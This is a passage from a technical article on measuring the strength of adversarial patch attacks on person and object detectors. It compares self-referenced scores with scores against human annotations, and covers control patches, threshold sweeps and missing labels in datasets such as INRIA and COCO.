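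Diochnos and colleagues show this with inputs that are strings of random bits. The correct answer is "yes" when every bit on a certain list is 1, and the classifier has to learn the list. Suppose the true list has 4 bits and the classifier has learned those 4 plus 96 unnecessary ones. It outputs "no" for almost every input. According to their formula, an attacker must flip about 50 bits on average to change that output. But flipping about 2 is enough to make it wrong, because setting all 4 true bits to 1 changes the correct answer to "yes" while the classifier still outputs "no". The classifier therefore looks 25 times as robust if robustness is measured by changes in output instead of errors.

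In a patch attack on a person detector, the correct answer usually stays the same, since someone holding a printed square is still a person. It can change if, for example, the patch completely covers a small figure. But detectors are regularly wrong even before the attack. YOLOv10's clean AP was 0.59 in 2026 tests by Bayer and colleagues. So for detectors, the gap between changed predictions and errors comes mostly from mistakes the detector was already making.

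Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, separate those earlier mistakes from the attack's effect. They consider a classifier with two classes and an attacker who can move an input by a distance of up to ε, and they show that

robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is the share of inputs the classifier gets wrong without an attack. Boundary error is the share it gets right but which lie close enough to its decision boundary for an attacker to push them across.

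Their toy example shows why both natural error and boundary error matter. Inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the correct label alternates in stripes of width ε. The ideal classifier makes no natural errors, but an attacker can push any input across a boundary, so its robust error is 1. A classifier that always answers "positive" has a natural error of 1/2, but no attack can change its answer, so its boundary error is 0 and its robust error is 1/2. A score based only on change would rate this classifier as perfect. Similarly, a detector that returned the same boxes for every image would keep a self-referenced score of 100% under any attack.

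There is a reasonable argument for measuring change alone. *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (2024) describes robustness as essentially stability around natural inputs, which doesn't inherently require labels. TRADES, the training method that Zhang and colleagues derived from their formula, includes a term that penalises differences between the classifier's outputs on the original and altered inputs without using the correct label. *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* also notes that this term pulls the two outputs together even when the original one was wrong. TRADES balances it with another term that rewards correct answers, but self-referenced scoring has no equivalent.

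The split into natural and boundary error carries over to a detector's recall at a fixed confidence threshold. People missed on the clean images correspond to natural error, and people found there but lost under attack correspond to boundary error. There are three differences:

- Zhang and colleagues assume a worst-case attacker, who would leave an input alone if the classifier already gets it wrong, so an original mistake always stays in the total. A patch test scores one particular altered image, in which the detector may find someone it missed before.
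- A detector can also report objects that don't exist, which has no direct counterpart in this kind of classification.
- AP doesn't split this way at all, because it depends on how boxes rank across images.

### One thousand people

Suppose a test set contains 1,000 annotated people. On the clean images, the detector finds 800 of them and produces 50 false boxes. Under attack, it still finds 240 of those 800 people and produces 20 of the same false boxes, and it also finds 30 people it missed on the clean images. The confidence threshold is the same throughout, and the attack creates no new false boxes.

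| Measure | Clean | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Recall against annotations | 800/1,000 = 80% | 270/1,000 = 27% |
| Self-referenced recall | 850/850 = 100% | 260/850 = 30.6% |
| Share of the 800 people still found | 800/800 = 100% | 240/800 = 30% |

The attack lowers recall by 53 points, lowers it by 69.4 points, or removes 70% of the people the detector first found. All three statements are correct, but they differ in how they treat the original misses, the original false alarms and the people the detector newly found.

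#### Original misses vanish from the count

The detector missed 200 people on the clean images. They belong to the 1,000 but not to the 850. Against the annotations, the number of people missed under attack is

200 missed before + 560 lost − 30 newly found = 730

Zhang and colleagues' worst-case attacker would not have revealed the 30, so the total would be 760. Self-referenced recall leaves out the 200, so it would be the same if the detector had missed many more people. With 1,600 annotated people and the same boxes, the attack would lower recall against annotations from 50% to 16.9%, but it would still lower self-referenced recall from 100% to 30.6%.

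#### False alarms become objects to protect

The reference labels include the 50 false boxes, so removing 30 of them counts as success for the attack and accounts for 3.5 points of the 69.4-point drop in recall. The effect on the total is small here because the attack removes false boxes and boxes around real people at similar rates. Self-referenced recall would be 28.2% if the attack had removed all 50 false boxes and 34.1% if it had removed none.

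In an extreme case, a patch could remove all 50 false boxes and none of the correct ones. Self-referenced recall would fall to 94.1%, which looks like a weak attack. Measured against the annotations, the patch would have improved the detector, since recall would stay at 80% and precision would rise from 94.1% to 100%.

The number of false boxes in the labels depends on the detector and the reference threshold, and a lower threshold lets in more. Pato and colleagues added up the confidence that Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN assigned to all their boxes on COCO. For both detectors, more than half of the total went to false positives. That total includes many low-confidence boxes that a threshold of 0.5 would exclude, so false positives would make up a smaller share of the reference labels.

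#### Newly found people count as errors

An attack could reveal people through its effect on non-maximum suppression. If two people overlap in the picture, the confident box around the person in front can suppress the box around the person behind. When a patch removes the front box, the detector can output the other one.

The 30 new detections raise recall against the annotations by 3 points. They don't change self-referenced recall, because they match none of the 850 reference boxes, but they lower self-referenced precision, because they count as false positives. Precision under attack is 270/290 = 93.1% against the annotations and 260/290 = 89.7% against the detector's own labels.

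Cheng and colleagues mention that their patch sometimes makes detectors draw new "person" boxes in the wrong position. Under self-referenced scoring, such a box counts the same as a correct box around someone the detector had missed.

### Which conclusions survive

Self-referenced recall can still support a claim about hidden people if the clean output contained few false boxes. In the example, the detector still finds 260 reference boxes under attack, and at most 50 of them can be false. It therefore still detects between 210 and 260 of the 800 people, or 26.3% to 32.5%. The true figure is 30%.

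In general, if self-referenced recall is s and the clean precision against annotations is q, the share of originally found people who remain lies between

(s − (1 − q))/q and s/q

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1. At the example's clean precision of 94.1%, the range is about 6 points wide. If the precision were 70%, the same recall of 30.6% would be compatible with anything from 0.8% to 43.7%.

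A reader who knows that clean precision was high can accept that the patch hides most of the people this detector would otherwise find. Small drops are less informative because, when 5.9% of the boxes are false, the boxes lost in a fall from 100% to 95% might all be false ones.

Self-referenced recall can't support a statement such as "the detector finds only 31% of people", because it leaves out the people the detector missed before the attack. Self-referenced AP doesn't give the share of people hidden either, because it also depends on how the new and surviving boxes rank by confidence. *DAP* (2023), which presents another patch for evading person detectors, calculates mAP against each detector's clean boxes and reports 93.46% "attack success" against YOLOv3-tiny. That figure appears to be 100% minus the mAP, so it doesn't mean that 93.46% of the people disappeared.

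### Two patches on one detector

When researchers test two patches on the same detector and images, they score both against the same reference labels. Both scores therefore leave out the objects the detector originally missed and include the same false boxes. These shared errors are less likely to distort the ranking of the patches than either individual score. Comparisons between different detectors lack this protection.

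The order can still change if the patches affect false boxes or previously missed people differently. Let patch A be the attack from the 1,000-person example, and compare it with patch B:

| | Patch A | Patch B |
|---|---|---|
| Originally found people who remain | 240 | 235 |
| Original false boxes that remain | 20 | 40 |
| Newly found people | 30 | 5 |
| Self-referenced recall | 30.6% | 32.4% |
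| Recall against annotations | 27.0% | 24.0% |

B hides more of the people the detector had found and leaves fewer people detected overall. A scores as the stronger attack on self-referenced recall only because it removes more false alarms.

A reversal like this can happen only when the two patches' scores are fairly close. The 50 false boxes among the 850 reference labels can shift the comparison by at most 5.9 points of self-referenced recall. If the gap is wider than that, the patch with the lower score must have hidden more of the people the detector originally found. The order by recall against annotations is less certain, because the patches could also differ in how many of the 200 missed people they reveal. They probably reveal few in practice, but self-referenced labels can't measure how many.

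AP is more vulnerable, because a newly found person with a high confidence pushes correct boxes down the ranking. Suppose two patches on the street photograph, one striped and one dotted, have these effects:

| | Striped patch | Dotted patch |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes under attack | distant figure (0.90), man (0.70) | man (0.70) |
| Self-referenced AP | 0.167 | 0.333 |
| AP against annotations | 0.667 | 0.333 |

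The striped patch beats the dotted patch by a factor of two when the detector's own labels serve as ground truth, even though the detector still finds two people with the striped patch and only one with the dotted patch. Measured against the annotations, the striped patch raises AP above the clean score of 0.556, because the detector loses a false alarm and one person but gains another person at the top of its list of detections.

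Published comparisons of attacks include both narrow and wide gaps. On YOLOv2, the texture of Hu, Huang and colleagues scored an AP of 0.362, slightly worse than the 0.352 of the copied patch of Thys and colleagues, since a lower AP means a stronger attack. A few false boxes could reverse that order, and using the reproduced patch instead would reverse it. In tests by Cheng and colleagues without random transformations, their own patch beats that of Thys and colleagues by only 0.8 points of AP. With rotation, noise and lighting changes, the lead grows to 12.8 points, which differences in labelling are much less likely to explain.

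In Thys and colleagues' results, recall differs by almost 13 points between the objectness patch and the combined patch. False boxes could account for that gap only if at least one in eight of YOLOv2's clean detections were false.

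## Control patches and confidence thresholds

A plain square of cardboard on someone's chest makes that person harder to detect because it hides part of the body. If the detector's clean confidence was 0.53 and the cut-off is 0.50, the cardboard alone may cause the detector to miss the person. Self-referenced scores start at 100%, so their drop includes these losses as well as those caused by the adversarial pattern.

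A covered person can also count as missed even when the detector still reports a confident box. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (Liang, Luo and Yuan, 2026) points out that when something covers the middle of a person, a tight box loses overlap, while a loose one keeps enough to pass the IoU test. A blank patch can therefore cause more misses for a precise detector than for an imprecise one.

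### Subtracting the control

A control patch measures the effect of covering. It is grey, white or random, and the researcher puts it on the same people as the adversarial patch, at the same size and position. If the test rotates the adversarial patch or changes its brightness, the control needs the same treatment. The part of the fall that the pattern itself explains is then

excess drop = score with the control patch − score with the adversarial patch

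Thys and colleagues included such a control in 2019. They put a patch of random noise through the same random transformations as their trained patches, and YOLOv2's recall fell from 100% to 87.14%.

| What the patch lowers | Recall | Total drop | Drop with random noise | Excess drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objectness | 26.46% | 73.5 | 12.9 | 60.7 |
| Objectness × class probability | 39.31% | 60.7 | 12.9 | 47.8 |
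| Class probability | 77.58% | 22.4 | 12.9 | 9.6 |

The control barely changes how effective the objectness patch looks. But random noise accounts for more than half of the drop from the class-probability patch, so with the control that attack looks weak rather than moderate.

### What the published controls show

Three later papers report controls on the INRIA test set. All of these scores are self-referenced.

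| Study | Detectors | Control | Score with the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thys and colleagues | YOLOv2 | Random noise | 87.14% (recall) |
| Hu, Kung and colleagues | Six | Grey | 61.54% to 74.17% |
| | | Random | 73.00% to 78.91% |
| | | White | 59.66% to 74.93% |
| Huang, Chen and colleagues | Eight | Grey | 61.75% to 81.86% |
| | | Random noise | 63.41% to 82.44% |
| | | White | 60.35% to 80.20% |
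| Hu, Huang and colleagues | YOLOv2 | Texture of random colours | 96.3% |

In the two studies with several detectors, an untrained patch lowers the score by 18 to 40 points. That is enough to change the interpretation of some results, especially in transfer tests. The patch that Hu, Kung and colleagues trained on YOLOv4tiny lowers Faster R-CNN's score to 59.97%, but a grey patch lowers it to 61.54%, so the trained pattern accounts for less than 2 points of the 40-point fall. A patch they trained on YOLOv3 lowers the score slightly less than the grey patch does, to 61.78%.

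Huang, Chen and colleagues write that all the adversarial patches in their comparison perform much better than the controls, but this fits their own T-SEA patch better than the naturalistic patch of Hu, Kung and colleagues. The T-SEA patch, trained on YOLOv2, brings the average over seven other detectors down to 9.16%, while the naturalistic patch brings it down to 61.45%. The paper gives no average for the controls, but its figures for the grey control average 75.0%, so about 25 points of the naturalistic patch's 38.6-point drop come from covering. The T-SEA patch is 2.4 times as effective as the naturalistic one by total drop, and 4.9 times as effective by the drop beyond the grey control's.

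Subtracting a detector's control score from the score of every patch tested on it doesn't change how the patches rank on that detector. It can change how the detectors rank against each other, because each has its own control score.

#### Which control to use

The choice of control matters more in some set-ups than in others. In the T-SEA results, the grey, noise and white controls differ by at most 4 points on every detector. In the results of Hu, Kung and colleagues, the controls differ by 16 points on YOLOv4tiny, from 59.66% with white to 75.74% with random. Their patch for that detector scores 8.67%, so its excess drop is 51 points measured from white or 67 points measured from random. It is more cautious to report several controls and measure the excess drop from the one with the lowest score.

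*Making an Invisibility Cloak* (Wu, Lim et al., 2019) tested a wider range of controls on people in COCO images. A patch trained on YOLOv2 reduced the detector's AP from 63.6% on clean images to 10.7%.

| Patch on YOLOv2 | AP |
|---|---|
| None | 63.6% |
| Random | 52.0% |
| Single colour, picked as the most damaging to YOLOv2 | 48.5% |
| Grey | 48.0% |
| Crop of a Seurat painting | 43.4% |
| Trained patch | 10.7% |

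Searching for the worst colour worked no better than using plain grey. The painting, chosen because it resembles the trained patch and contains people and umbrellas, beat grey by almost 5 points on YOLOv2 but did worse than grey on some other detectors. An untrained but busy picture can apparently impair a detector a little. The natural control for a patch that looks like a dog is therefore an ordinary picture of a dog, which Hu, Kung and colleagues' main comparison doesn't include.

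In their tests with printed posters, Wu and colleagues also held the trained patch upside down as a control. This keeps the colours, contrast and amount of detail, and changes only the arrangement. The upside-down patch performed poorly, which suggests that the detectors were reacting to the specific pattern rather than to any busy poster of that size.

#### The dataset changes the control

Cheng and colleagues found that a patch of Gaussian noise lowered AP to 0.89 on images from COCO. They attributed this to the many partly visible people in those images and concluded that INRIA is better suited to such attacks. Their explanation is plausible, since a patch leaves less of the body visible when someone is shown only from the waist up. But using a control patch on the same images would also solve the problem, and researchers could keep the harder dataset.

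The object class can matter even more. Wu and colleagues took a patch that they had trained to hide people and put it on objects of all 20 PASCAL VOC classes. They concluded that it works on almost all of them, with a grey patch as a check on covering. Four of the classes:

| Class | Clean AP | AP with grey | AP with the person patch | Excess drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane | 77.5% | 3.0% | 2.0% | 1.0 |
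| Motorbike | 81.4% | 15.9% | 12.3% | 3.6 |
| Person | 83.3% | 35.8% | 5.5% | 30.3 |
| TV | 75.4% | 61.8% | 12.4% | 49.4 |

The excess drop is below 10 points for 12 of the 20 classes. A patch trained on horses leaves motorbikes at 26.6%, so it does less damage than a blank grey patch. The evidence for transfer is good for televisions and cows but weak for aeroplanes.

### When the control leaves nothing to hide

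The grey control patch had already reduced aeroplane AP to 3%, so no pattern could have lowered it by more than another 3 points. The aeroplane result therefore doesn't show that the person patch is harmless to aeroplane detection. Subtracting the control's effect understates an attack when the control alone causes most of the drop in AP.

Liang and colleagues avoid this by scoring the adversarial patch only on images where the model still locates the person under a matching grey patch. Their conditional attack success rate is the share of those images on which the adversarial patch then defeats the model:

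cASR = (images located under grey but not under the adversarial patch) / (images located under grey)

Suppose a detector finds 100 people in clean images. It still finds 70 of them when grey patches are added and 28 when adversarial patches are added. Of those 28, 25 are also among the 70.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Total drop | 100 − 28 | 72 points |
| Excess drop | 70 − 28 | 42 points |
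| Excess as a share of the control score | 42/70 | 60% |
| Conditional success rate | (70 − 25)/70 | 64% |

The last two results differ only because the detector finds 3 people under the adversarial patch whom it misses under the grey one. A reader who has only a paper's summary recall scores can therefore divide the excess drop by the control score to get a lower limit for the conditional rate. The same division with AP gives only a rough guide.

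The conditional rate also has drawbacks. It needs results for each person or image, and every model gets its own set of survivors. One model in the study, InternVL3-2B, which draws a box in response to a written request, kept only 305 of 999 driving photographs, so its rate is weak evidence about the other 694. Its clean accuracy of 27.6% corresponds to about 276 photographs, so the grey patch evidently helped it find some people.

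### One patch, three scores

Controls also help with the conflicting scores that later papers give for the patch of Thys and colleagues against YOLOv2. The settings behind three of these scores differ, and the papers leave several of them out:

| | Hu, Kung and colleagues | Huang, Chen and colleagues | Hu, Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score with the patch | 2.13% | 5.66% | 35.2% |
| Score with a random pattern | 75.03% | 70.67% | 96.3% |
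| Excess drop | 72.9 | 65.0 | 61.1 |
| Where the pattern came from | Not clear | Probably retrained | Copied from the original paper |
| Patch size in the test | 20% of the box | Not given | Random, range not given |
| Random transformations in the test | None | Not given | Probably scale, contrast, brightness, noise and warping |
| Reference threshold | Not given | Not given | 0.5 |

The Thys patch was probably retrained for the T-SEA paper, which lists a separate version for each of eight detectors. The paper gives the patch scale Thys and colleagues used in training (the length of the patch relative to the box) as 0.2. It also states that all the methods it compares cover the same area in the test, but omits the size of that area.

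How far can each setting explain the gap?

The copied patch and the one that Hu, Huang and colleagues remade differ by only 2.6 points, but retraining a patch can change its score by more than that. *Supplemental Materials for Naturalistic Physical Adversarial Patch for Object Detectors* (2021) reports an average of 14.95% on YOLOv4tiny for three patches trained from different random starting points. One of them scores 8.67% in the main paper, so the other two must average about 18.1%. These are naturalistic patches on another detector, but if the Thys method varies even half as much, that would be enough to explain the gap between 2.13% and 5.66%.

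Hu, Kung and colleagues trained a patch without transformations and then tested it with them. Rotation alone raised its score from 8.67% to 13.42%, and all the transformations together raised it to 63.37%. That is close to the 64.74% for a grey patch on the same detector, but the grey patch had no transformations, so the two scores aren't properly comparable. The 14-point rise that Cheng and colleagues found for the Thys patch is probably a better guide, because Thys and colleagues trained their patch to withstand transformations. A rise of that size would account for about half of the gap between 5.66% and 35.2%.

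Nobody trained the random patterns, so the three tests must differ in something besides the quality of the adversarial patch to give them scores of 75.03%, 70.67% and 96.3%. Smaller patches or a lower confidence cut-off in scoring would produce this difference in the test by Hu, Huang and colleagues. Their random texture is also a repeating pattern of colours, which may disturb YOLOv2 less than pixel noise does.

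The raw scores span 33 points but the excess drops span only 12, and the 60.7 points of recall that Thys and colleagues found lie just below that range. Part of this agreement arises because scores cannot fall below zero, so it does not show that the controls have reconciled the papers. The excess drop cannot exceed the control score, which was 70.67 points for random noise in the T-SEA test. The patched scores are 3%, 8% and 37% of their control scores, about as wide a spread as the raw scores have.

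The papers agree that the pattern does far more than cover people, but they don't establish how much more. Because some patch sizes and thresholds are missing, it is impossible to tell how much each cause contributes to the gap. Both groups that omit these values have released code, which might supply them if the published runs used its defaults. A firmer answer would require running one copied pattern through all three set-ups and changing one setting at a time.

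### The reference threshold

A low reference threshold adds boxes to the reference labels that almost any disturbance can remove, such as those around distant or half-hidden people. This can make the attack look stronger than it is. A high threshold keeps only people the detector finds easily, so the score measures the attack only on those people.

Suppose a detector outputs 200 "person" boxes on the clean images with a confidence of at least 0.25. The researcher puts a patch on each and counts a box as surviving if a matching prediction still meets that threshold.

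| Clean confidence | Boxes | Survive a grey patch | Survive the adversarial patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 to 0.50 | 40 | 16 | 2 |
| 0.50 to 0.75 | 40 | 30 | 8 |
| 0.75 to 1.00 | 120 | 114 | 60 |

The patches and the detector's outputs now stay exactly as they are, and only the reference threshold changes:

| Reference threshold | Reference boxes | Recall with grey | Recall with the adversarial patch | Total drop | Excess drop |
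|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 200 | 80% | 35% | 65 | 45 |
| 0.50 | 160 | 90% | 42.5% | 57.5 | 47.5 |
| 0.75 | 120 | 95% | 50% | 50 | 45 |

A researcher could report a drop of 65 points or 50 points from the same experiment, depending on the confidence threshold. The excess drop hardly changes, because the fragile boxes lower both the control score and the adversarial score. It won't always be this stable. If the adversarial patch hid every person from the detector, the excess drop would equal the control score and rise from 80 to 95 points as the threshold went up.

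#### The scoring threshold is a separate setting

The result in this example depends on holding the scoring threshold at 0.25. Raising the reference threshold alone makes an attack look weaker, but raising both thresholds together can make it look stronger. Suppose the detector finds a person with a confidence of 0.90 on the clean image and 0.45 with the patch. The person still counts as detected with the patch if both thresholds are 0.3, but counts as hidden if both are 0.5.

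AP calculations often use a very low scoring threshold so that the precision-recall curve is complete. *Benchmarking and deeper analysis of adversarial patch attack on object detectors* (Labarbarie, Chan-Hon-Tong and colleagues, 2022) used 0.0005 when scoring YOLOv2 against annotations. At that threshold, a person detected with a confidence of 0.01 still counts as found, even though a surveillance system with a cut-off of 0.5 would show nothing. The same value would be useless as a reference threshold, because many near-random boxes would then count as people the patch is supposed to hide.

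The scoring threshold could also explain part of the disagreement over the Thys patch. A threshold of about 0.5 discards every box whose confidence a patch has pushed below that level, so it lowers the scores of both adversarial and control patches. T-SEA reports lower scores than Hu, Huang and colleagues for both kinds of patch. This is consistent with the threshold explanation, but larger patches would also lower both scores.

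#### Running a sweep

Since no single threshold is correct, researchers should report results for several. Reference thresholds of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 would cover the usual range. The main practical difficulty is that in the standard procedure the reference threshold also decides who wears a patch, so changing it changes the test images. The sweep can avoid this as follows:

1. Run the detector on the clean images and keep every box above the lowest reference threshold.
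2. Make one set of images with the adversarial patch on all of those people, and another with the control patch in the same places and at the same sizes.
3. Run the detector on both sets with a scoring threshold no higher than the lowest reference threshold, and save all the predictions.
4. Calculate the clean, control and adversarial scores for each reference threshold, and give the number of reference boxes next to them.
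5. Repeat the calculation with higher scoring thresholds, but never above the reference threshold.

The detector runs only three times over the test set, and all later results are computed from the saved boxes. Recall is easier to interpret than AP when sweeping the reference threshold. Under attack, boxes left out of the reference because they scored below the current threshold can rank above reference boxes whose scores have dropped, and they then lower AP as false positives.

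In their filmed tests of printed clothes, Hu, Huang and colleagues calculated the attack success rate at nine confidence thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9 and averaged the results. Against YOLOv2, their adversarial clothing had an average success rate of 0.743, compared with 0.087 for clothing with random colours. They also plotted recall at every confidence threshold, which is more useful than the average to someone who runs a detector at one threshold. An average of 0.5 could mean that the attack works half the time at every threshold, or that it always fails below 0.5 and always succeeds above it.

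## Scoring against human annotations

Control patches and threshold sweeps make a self-referenced score easier to interpret, but the detector's output still determines which people the score includes. Human annotations replace that output with the same list of people for every detector and attack.

### The procedure

1. Choose a dataset and fix the version of its annotations, the image size, and any rule for leaving out images or objects.
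2. Run the detector on the clean images and score its output against the annotations. The result is the clean baseline.
3. Attack the same images. If the attack is a patch, make a second set of images with a control patch.
4. Score all the outputs against the same annotations, with the same thresholds.
5. Report the clean, control and attacked scores as well as the drop.

The annotation version matters because relabelling can change a dataset considerably. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees et al., 2026) found 51,487 objects in COCO's 5,000 validation images, while the original annotations list 36,781.

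Image size can matter even more. When Winter and colleagues tested AFOG, a whole-image attack, the detector DETR had an mAP of 13.23% at the size the attack works with. After they resized the attacked images to their original dimensions, its mAP rose to 66.56%.

Readers can also use the clean baseline to check the set-up. Winter and colleagues measured baselines of 75.84% for one implementation of YOLOv3 and 78.72% for another.

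Controls work the same way as in self-referenced tests. In the 2026 tests by Bayer and colleagues, grey patches lowered YOLOv10's AP from 0.59 to 0.52.

### Points lost and percentage lost

A fall from 80% to 40% is a loss of 40 points, or half the clean score. If two attacks start from the same clean baseline, they rank the same way by points lost as by the fraction of the clean score lost. The two rankings can differ when the baselines differ, as they usually do between classes, detectors and papers.

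Saha, Subramanya and colleagues (2019), in *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection*, put a patch in the corner of each image to make YOLOv2 miss objects of one chosen class. Two of their attacks swap places depending on the measure:

| Class under attack | Clean AP | AP under attack | Points lost | Percentage lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow | 85.19% | 54.03% | 31.2 | 36.6% |
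| Boat | 66.58% | 38.46% | 28.1 | 42.2% |

The same thing happens between detectors. In tests by Winter and colleagues, an attack called OSFD reduced YOLOv3's clean mAP by 91.3% and Mask R-CNN's by 85.5%. Mask R-CNN still lost more points (74, against 69 for YOLOv3) because its clean mAP was 11 points higher. It therefore looks more fragile when the loss is measured in points, even though it scores about 13% under attack and YOLOv3 scores under 7%.

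A paper should give the absolute scores so that readers can calculate both measures, since neither is right for every purpose. With self-referenced labels the two are identical, because the clean score is 100%. Comparisons between a self-referenced drop and an annotated one should therefore use the percentage drop, though even that won't match exactly. In the earlier example with 1,000 people, the attack removes 66% of the clean recall when scored against annotations and 69.4% when scored against the detector's own boxes.

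### A benchmark built on annotations

Winter and colleagues scored seven COCO-trained detectors against the annotations of the PASCAL VOC 2007 test set, at an IoU of 0.5. They tested only whole-image attacks. The table shows the clean baselines and the percentage of mAP lost to three of the attacks. The EBAD and OSFD results use the images made with YOLOv3 as the target.

| Detector | Clean mAP | EBAD (mislabelling) | OSFD (any error) | PhantomSponges (fabrication) |
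|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 75.8% | 74.5% | 91.3% | 16.0% |
| FCOS | 78.9% | 39.0% | 92.6% | 18.8% |
| Faster R-CNN | 79.3% | 72.5% | 90.7% | 17.2% |
| DETR | 80.3% | 53.9% | 89.5% | 18.4% |
| Mask R-CNN | 86.9% | 17.1% | 85.5% | 10.9% |
| YOLOX | 87.5% | 12.1% | 84.3% | 19.1% |
| DINO | 89.6% | 4.5% | 27.3% | 2.3% |

OSFD transfers well to every detector except DINO, a recent transformer-based model. DINO's resistance may partly reflect how different it is from the surrogates, since none of the attacks were built on it. DINO's largest loss, 40.2%, came from OSFD images made on Mask R-CNN, which in this benchmark also uses a Swin transformer as its image-processing backbone.

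Winter and colleagues use AP<sub>loc</sub>, which ignores class names, and the classification success ratio to separate localisation errors from classification errors. The first section introduced both metrics and gave results for EBAD and OSFD. The EBAD results are consistent with an attack on class names, but the OSFD results are harder to interpret.

OSFD leaves YOLOv3 with an AP<sub>loc</sub> of 5.2% and a success ratio of 25.6%. The success ratio counts objects that the detector both finds and names correctly, so it must still find at least a quarter of them. Precision over that quarter can then average only about 20%, so many false boxes must rank above the correct ones. False boxes therefore lower AP<sub>loc</sub> as well as missed objects do, and a detector with a value near zero may still be finding objects.

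FCOS and Mask R-CNN also have identical published AP<sub>loc</sub> and success-ratio figures under every attack, although their mAP figures differ. One of the two rows is probably a copying error.

The benchmark also covers adversarial training, in which a detector learns from attacked images. Training YOLOv3 on OSFD images raised its mAP under OSFD from 6.6% to 69.1%, while its clean mAP fell from 75.8% to 73.5%. Replacing a quarter of the training images with strong EBAD images left mAP under OSFD nearly unchanged at 68.9% and raised it under the strongest EBAD attack from 53.5% to 64.8%. Scoring against human annotations shows the small drop in clean accuracy, which scoring each detector against its own clean predictions would have hidden.

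### What annotators leave out

Annotations have errors of their own, and the most common one is a missing object.

#### INRIA

*On the purity of training and testing data for learning* (Taiana, Nascimento and Bernardino, 2014) examines INRIA's annotations. The only label is "UprightPerson", which covers pedestrians and cyclists but excludes seated people. The annotators also left out people partly outside the picture. They labelled people systematically only above a height of about 90 pixels, and the more a person is occluded, the less likely they are to have a label. In one test image, 5 of 11 people have boxes.

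Annotators label pictures and models of people inconsistently. Some mannequins have "person" labels, a man on a poster does not, and only one person in a group painted on a wall has a label.

Taiana and colleagues relabelled the test set, including everyone taller than 25 pixels. They marked 806 people, compared with 589 in the original labels. They also marked 73 regions that were ambiguous or contained groups too dense to separate.

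#### COCO

COCO's annotators labeled up to ten objects per category individually and marked the rest as a crowd region. The scoring program ignores these regions, so an attack gets no credit for hiding someone in one. Singh, Yadav and colleagues (2024) found in *Benchmarking Object Detectors with COCO* that, even outside these regions, some objects have no label and some labels cover several objects, such as a bunch of bananas. Their corrected validation set, COCO-ReM, has 40,689 objects, about 11% more than the original.

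Penquitt and colleagues went further. They asked workers to mark every visible object, in three passes over each image, and had at least 11 people judge the class of each one. They did this for four datasets:

| Dataset | Original objects | Objects after relabelling | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 36,781 | 51,487 | 40.0% |
| PASCAL VOC | 31,561 | 34,262 | 8.6% |
| KITTI | 39,597 | 63,348 | 60.0% |
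| Cityscapes | 62,649 | 65,856 | 5.1% |

The 40% increase for COCO probably overstates how many objects its annotators missed. Experts who reviewed 600 of the images found that the original annotations lack 13.1% of the visible objects and the new ones lack 6.1%. The increase includes objects in regions that COCO had already marked as groups, which may explain much of the difference.

Most of the missing objects are small or ambiguous. Missing boxes amount to 44.1% of COCO's original count, but only 7.3% when the count is limited to objects at least 40 pixels tall whose class the annotators largely agreed on. For PASCAL VOC, the same restriction lowers the figure from 11.6% to 2.4%. Much smaller people are of little use in patch tests, because a patch on one would be only a few pixels wide. Setting a minimum height for people in the test therefore avoids most of the problem, provided that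 the scoring program also ignores detections below that height.

#### The effect on AP

Penquitt and colleagues scored six detectors against the old and new labels, averaging AP over the ten COCO thresholds. Four of them:

| Detector | COCO, old | COCO, new | VOC, old | VOC, new | KITTI, old | KITTI, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO | 56.9% | 52.1% | 80.0% | 73.8% | 29.2% | 39.4% |
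| RT-DETR | 52.4% | 47.2% | 70.3% | 64.2% | 78.5% | 27.3% |
| YOLOv8 | 51.7% | 47.8% | 74.4% | 67.4% | 74.7% | 26.7% |
| Faster R-CNN | 47.1% | 43.1% | 61.2% | 55.6% | 65.3% | 26.7% |

On COCO the six scores fall by 0.1 to 5.2 points, mainly because the detectors miss many of the newly labelled objects. The ranking stays nearly the same, although YOLOv8 narrowly overtakes RT-DETR.

The results on KITTI, a driving dataset, are very different. The detectors trained on its original labels lose 39 to 51 points, probably because they learned to ignore the objects that the annotators left out. Grounding DINO, which finds objects from a written description, gains 10 points and moves from well behind these detectors to well ahead of them. A robustness ranking on KITTI could therefore depend heavily on which labels the researchers use.

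None of these relabelling studies attacks a detector, so they measure only how relabelling affects the clean baseline. Its effect on the drop under attack could be larger or smaller.

### When a correct detection counts as false

If a detector finds a person whom the annotators left out, its box has nothing to match and counts as a false positive. In the street photograph from the first section, suppose that the annotator forgot the man at the crossing. He is the detector's most confident find, so the error goes to the top of the ranking:

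| Annotations | Clean AP | AP after an attack hides the man |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.556 | 0.167 |
| Man missing | 0.167 | 0.250 |

The attack lowers the detector's score by 39 points when the annotations are complete. If the man is missing from them, the attack appears to improve the detector, because it removes a correct detection that was counted as a false alarm.

A missing label can also make an attack look stronger than it is, especially when researchers put patches only on annotated people. Suppose a test has one labelled person, detected with confidence 0.9, and one unlabelled person, detected with confidence 0.5. Clean AP is 1. If a patch lowers the first person's confidence to 0.3, the unlabelled person, who counts as a false positive, ranks first and AP falls to 0.5. If both people were labelled, AP would stay at 1.

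Taiana and colleagues measured how much missing labels affect scores on INRIA. Of the FPDW detector's 292 false positives, only 26 (9%) were on unlabelled people, but such detections tend to have high confidence. The researchers compared 13 detectors at a strict setting that allows 0.01 false positives per image, or about three in the whole test set. With the new labels, the share of people the detectors missed fell by 8.9 percentage points on average, and FPDW's fell from 57.6% to 38.6%. The better detectors generally improved the most.

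These detectors date from 2014 or earlier. Current detectors find more small and partly hidden people, so scoring them against INRIA's original labels is probably even less fair. This is a better argument for self-referenced scoring on INRIA than most in the patch papers, but the newer labels would address the same problem without relying on the detector under attack.

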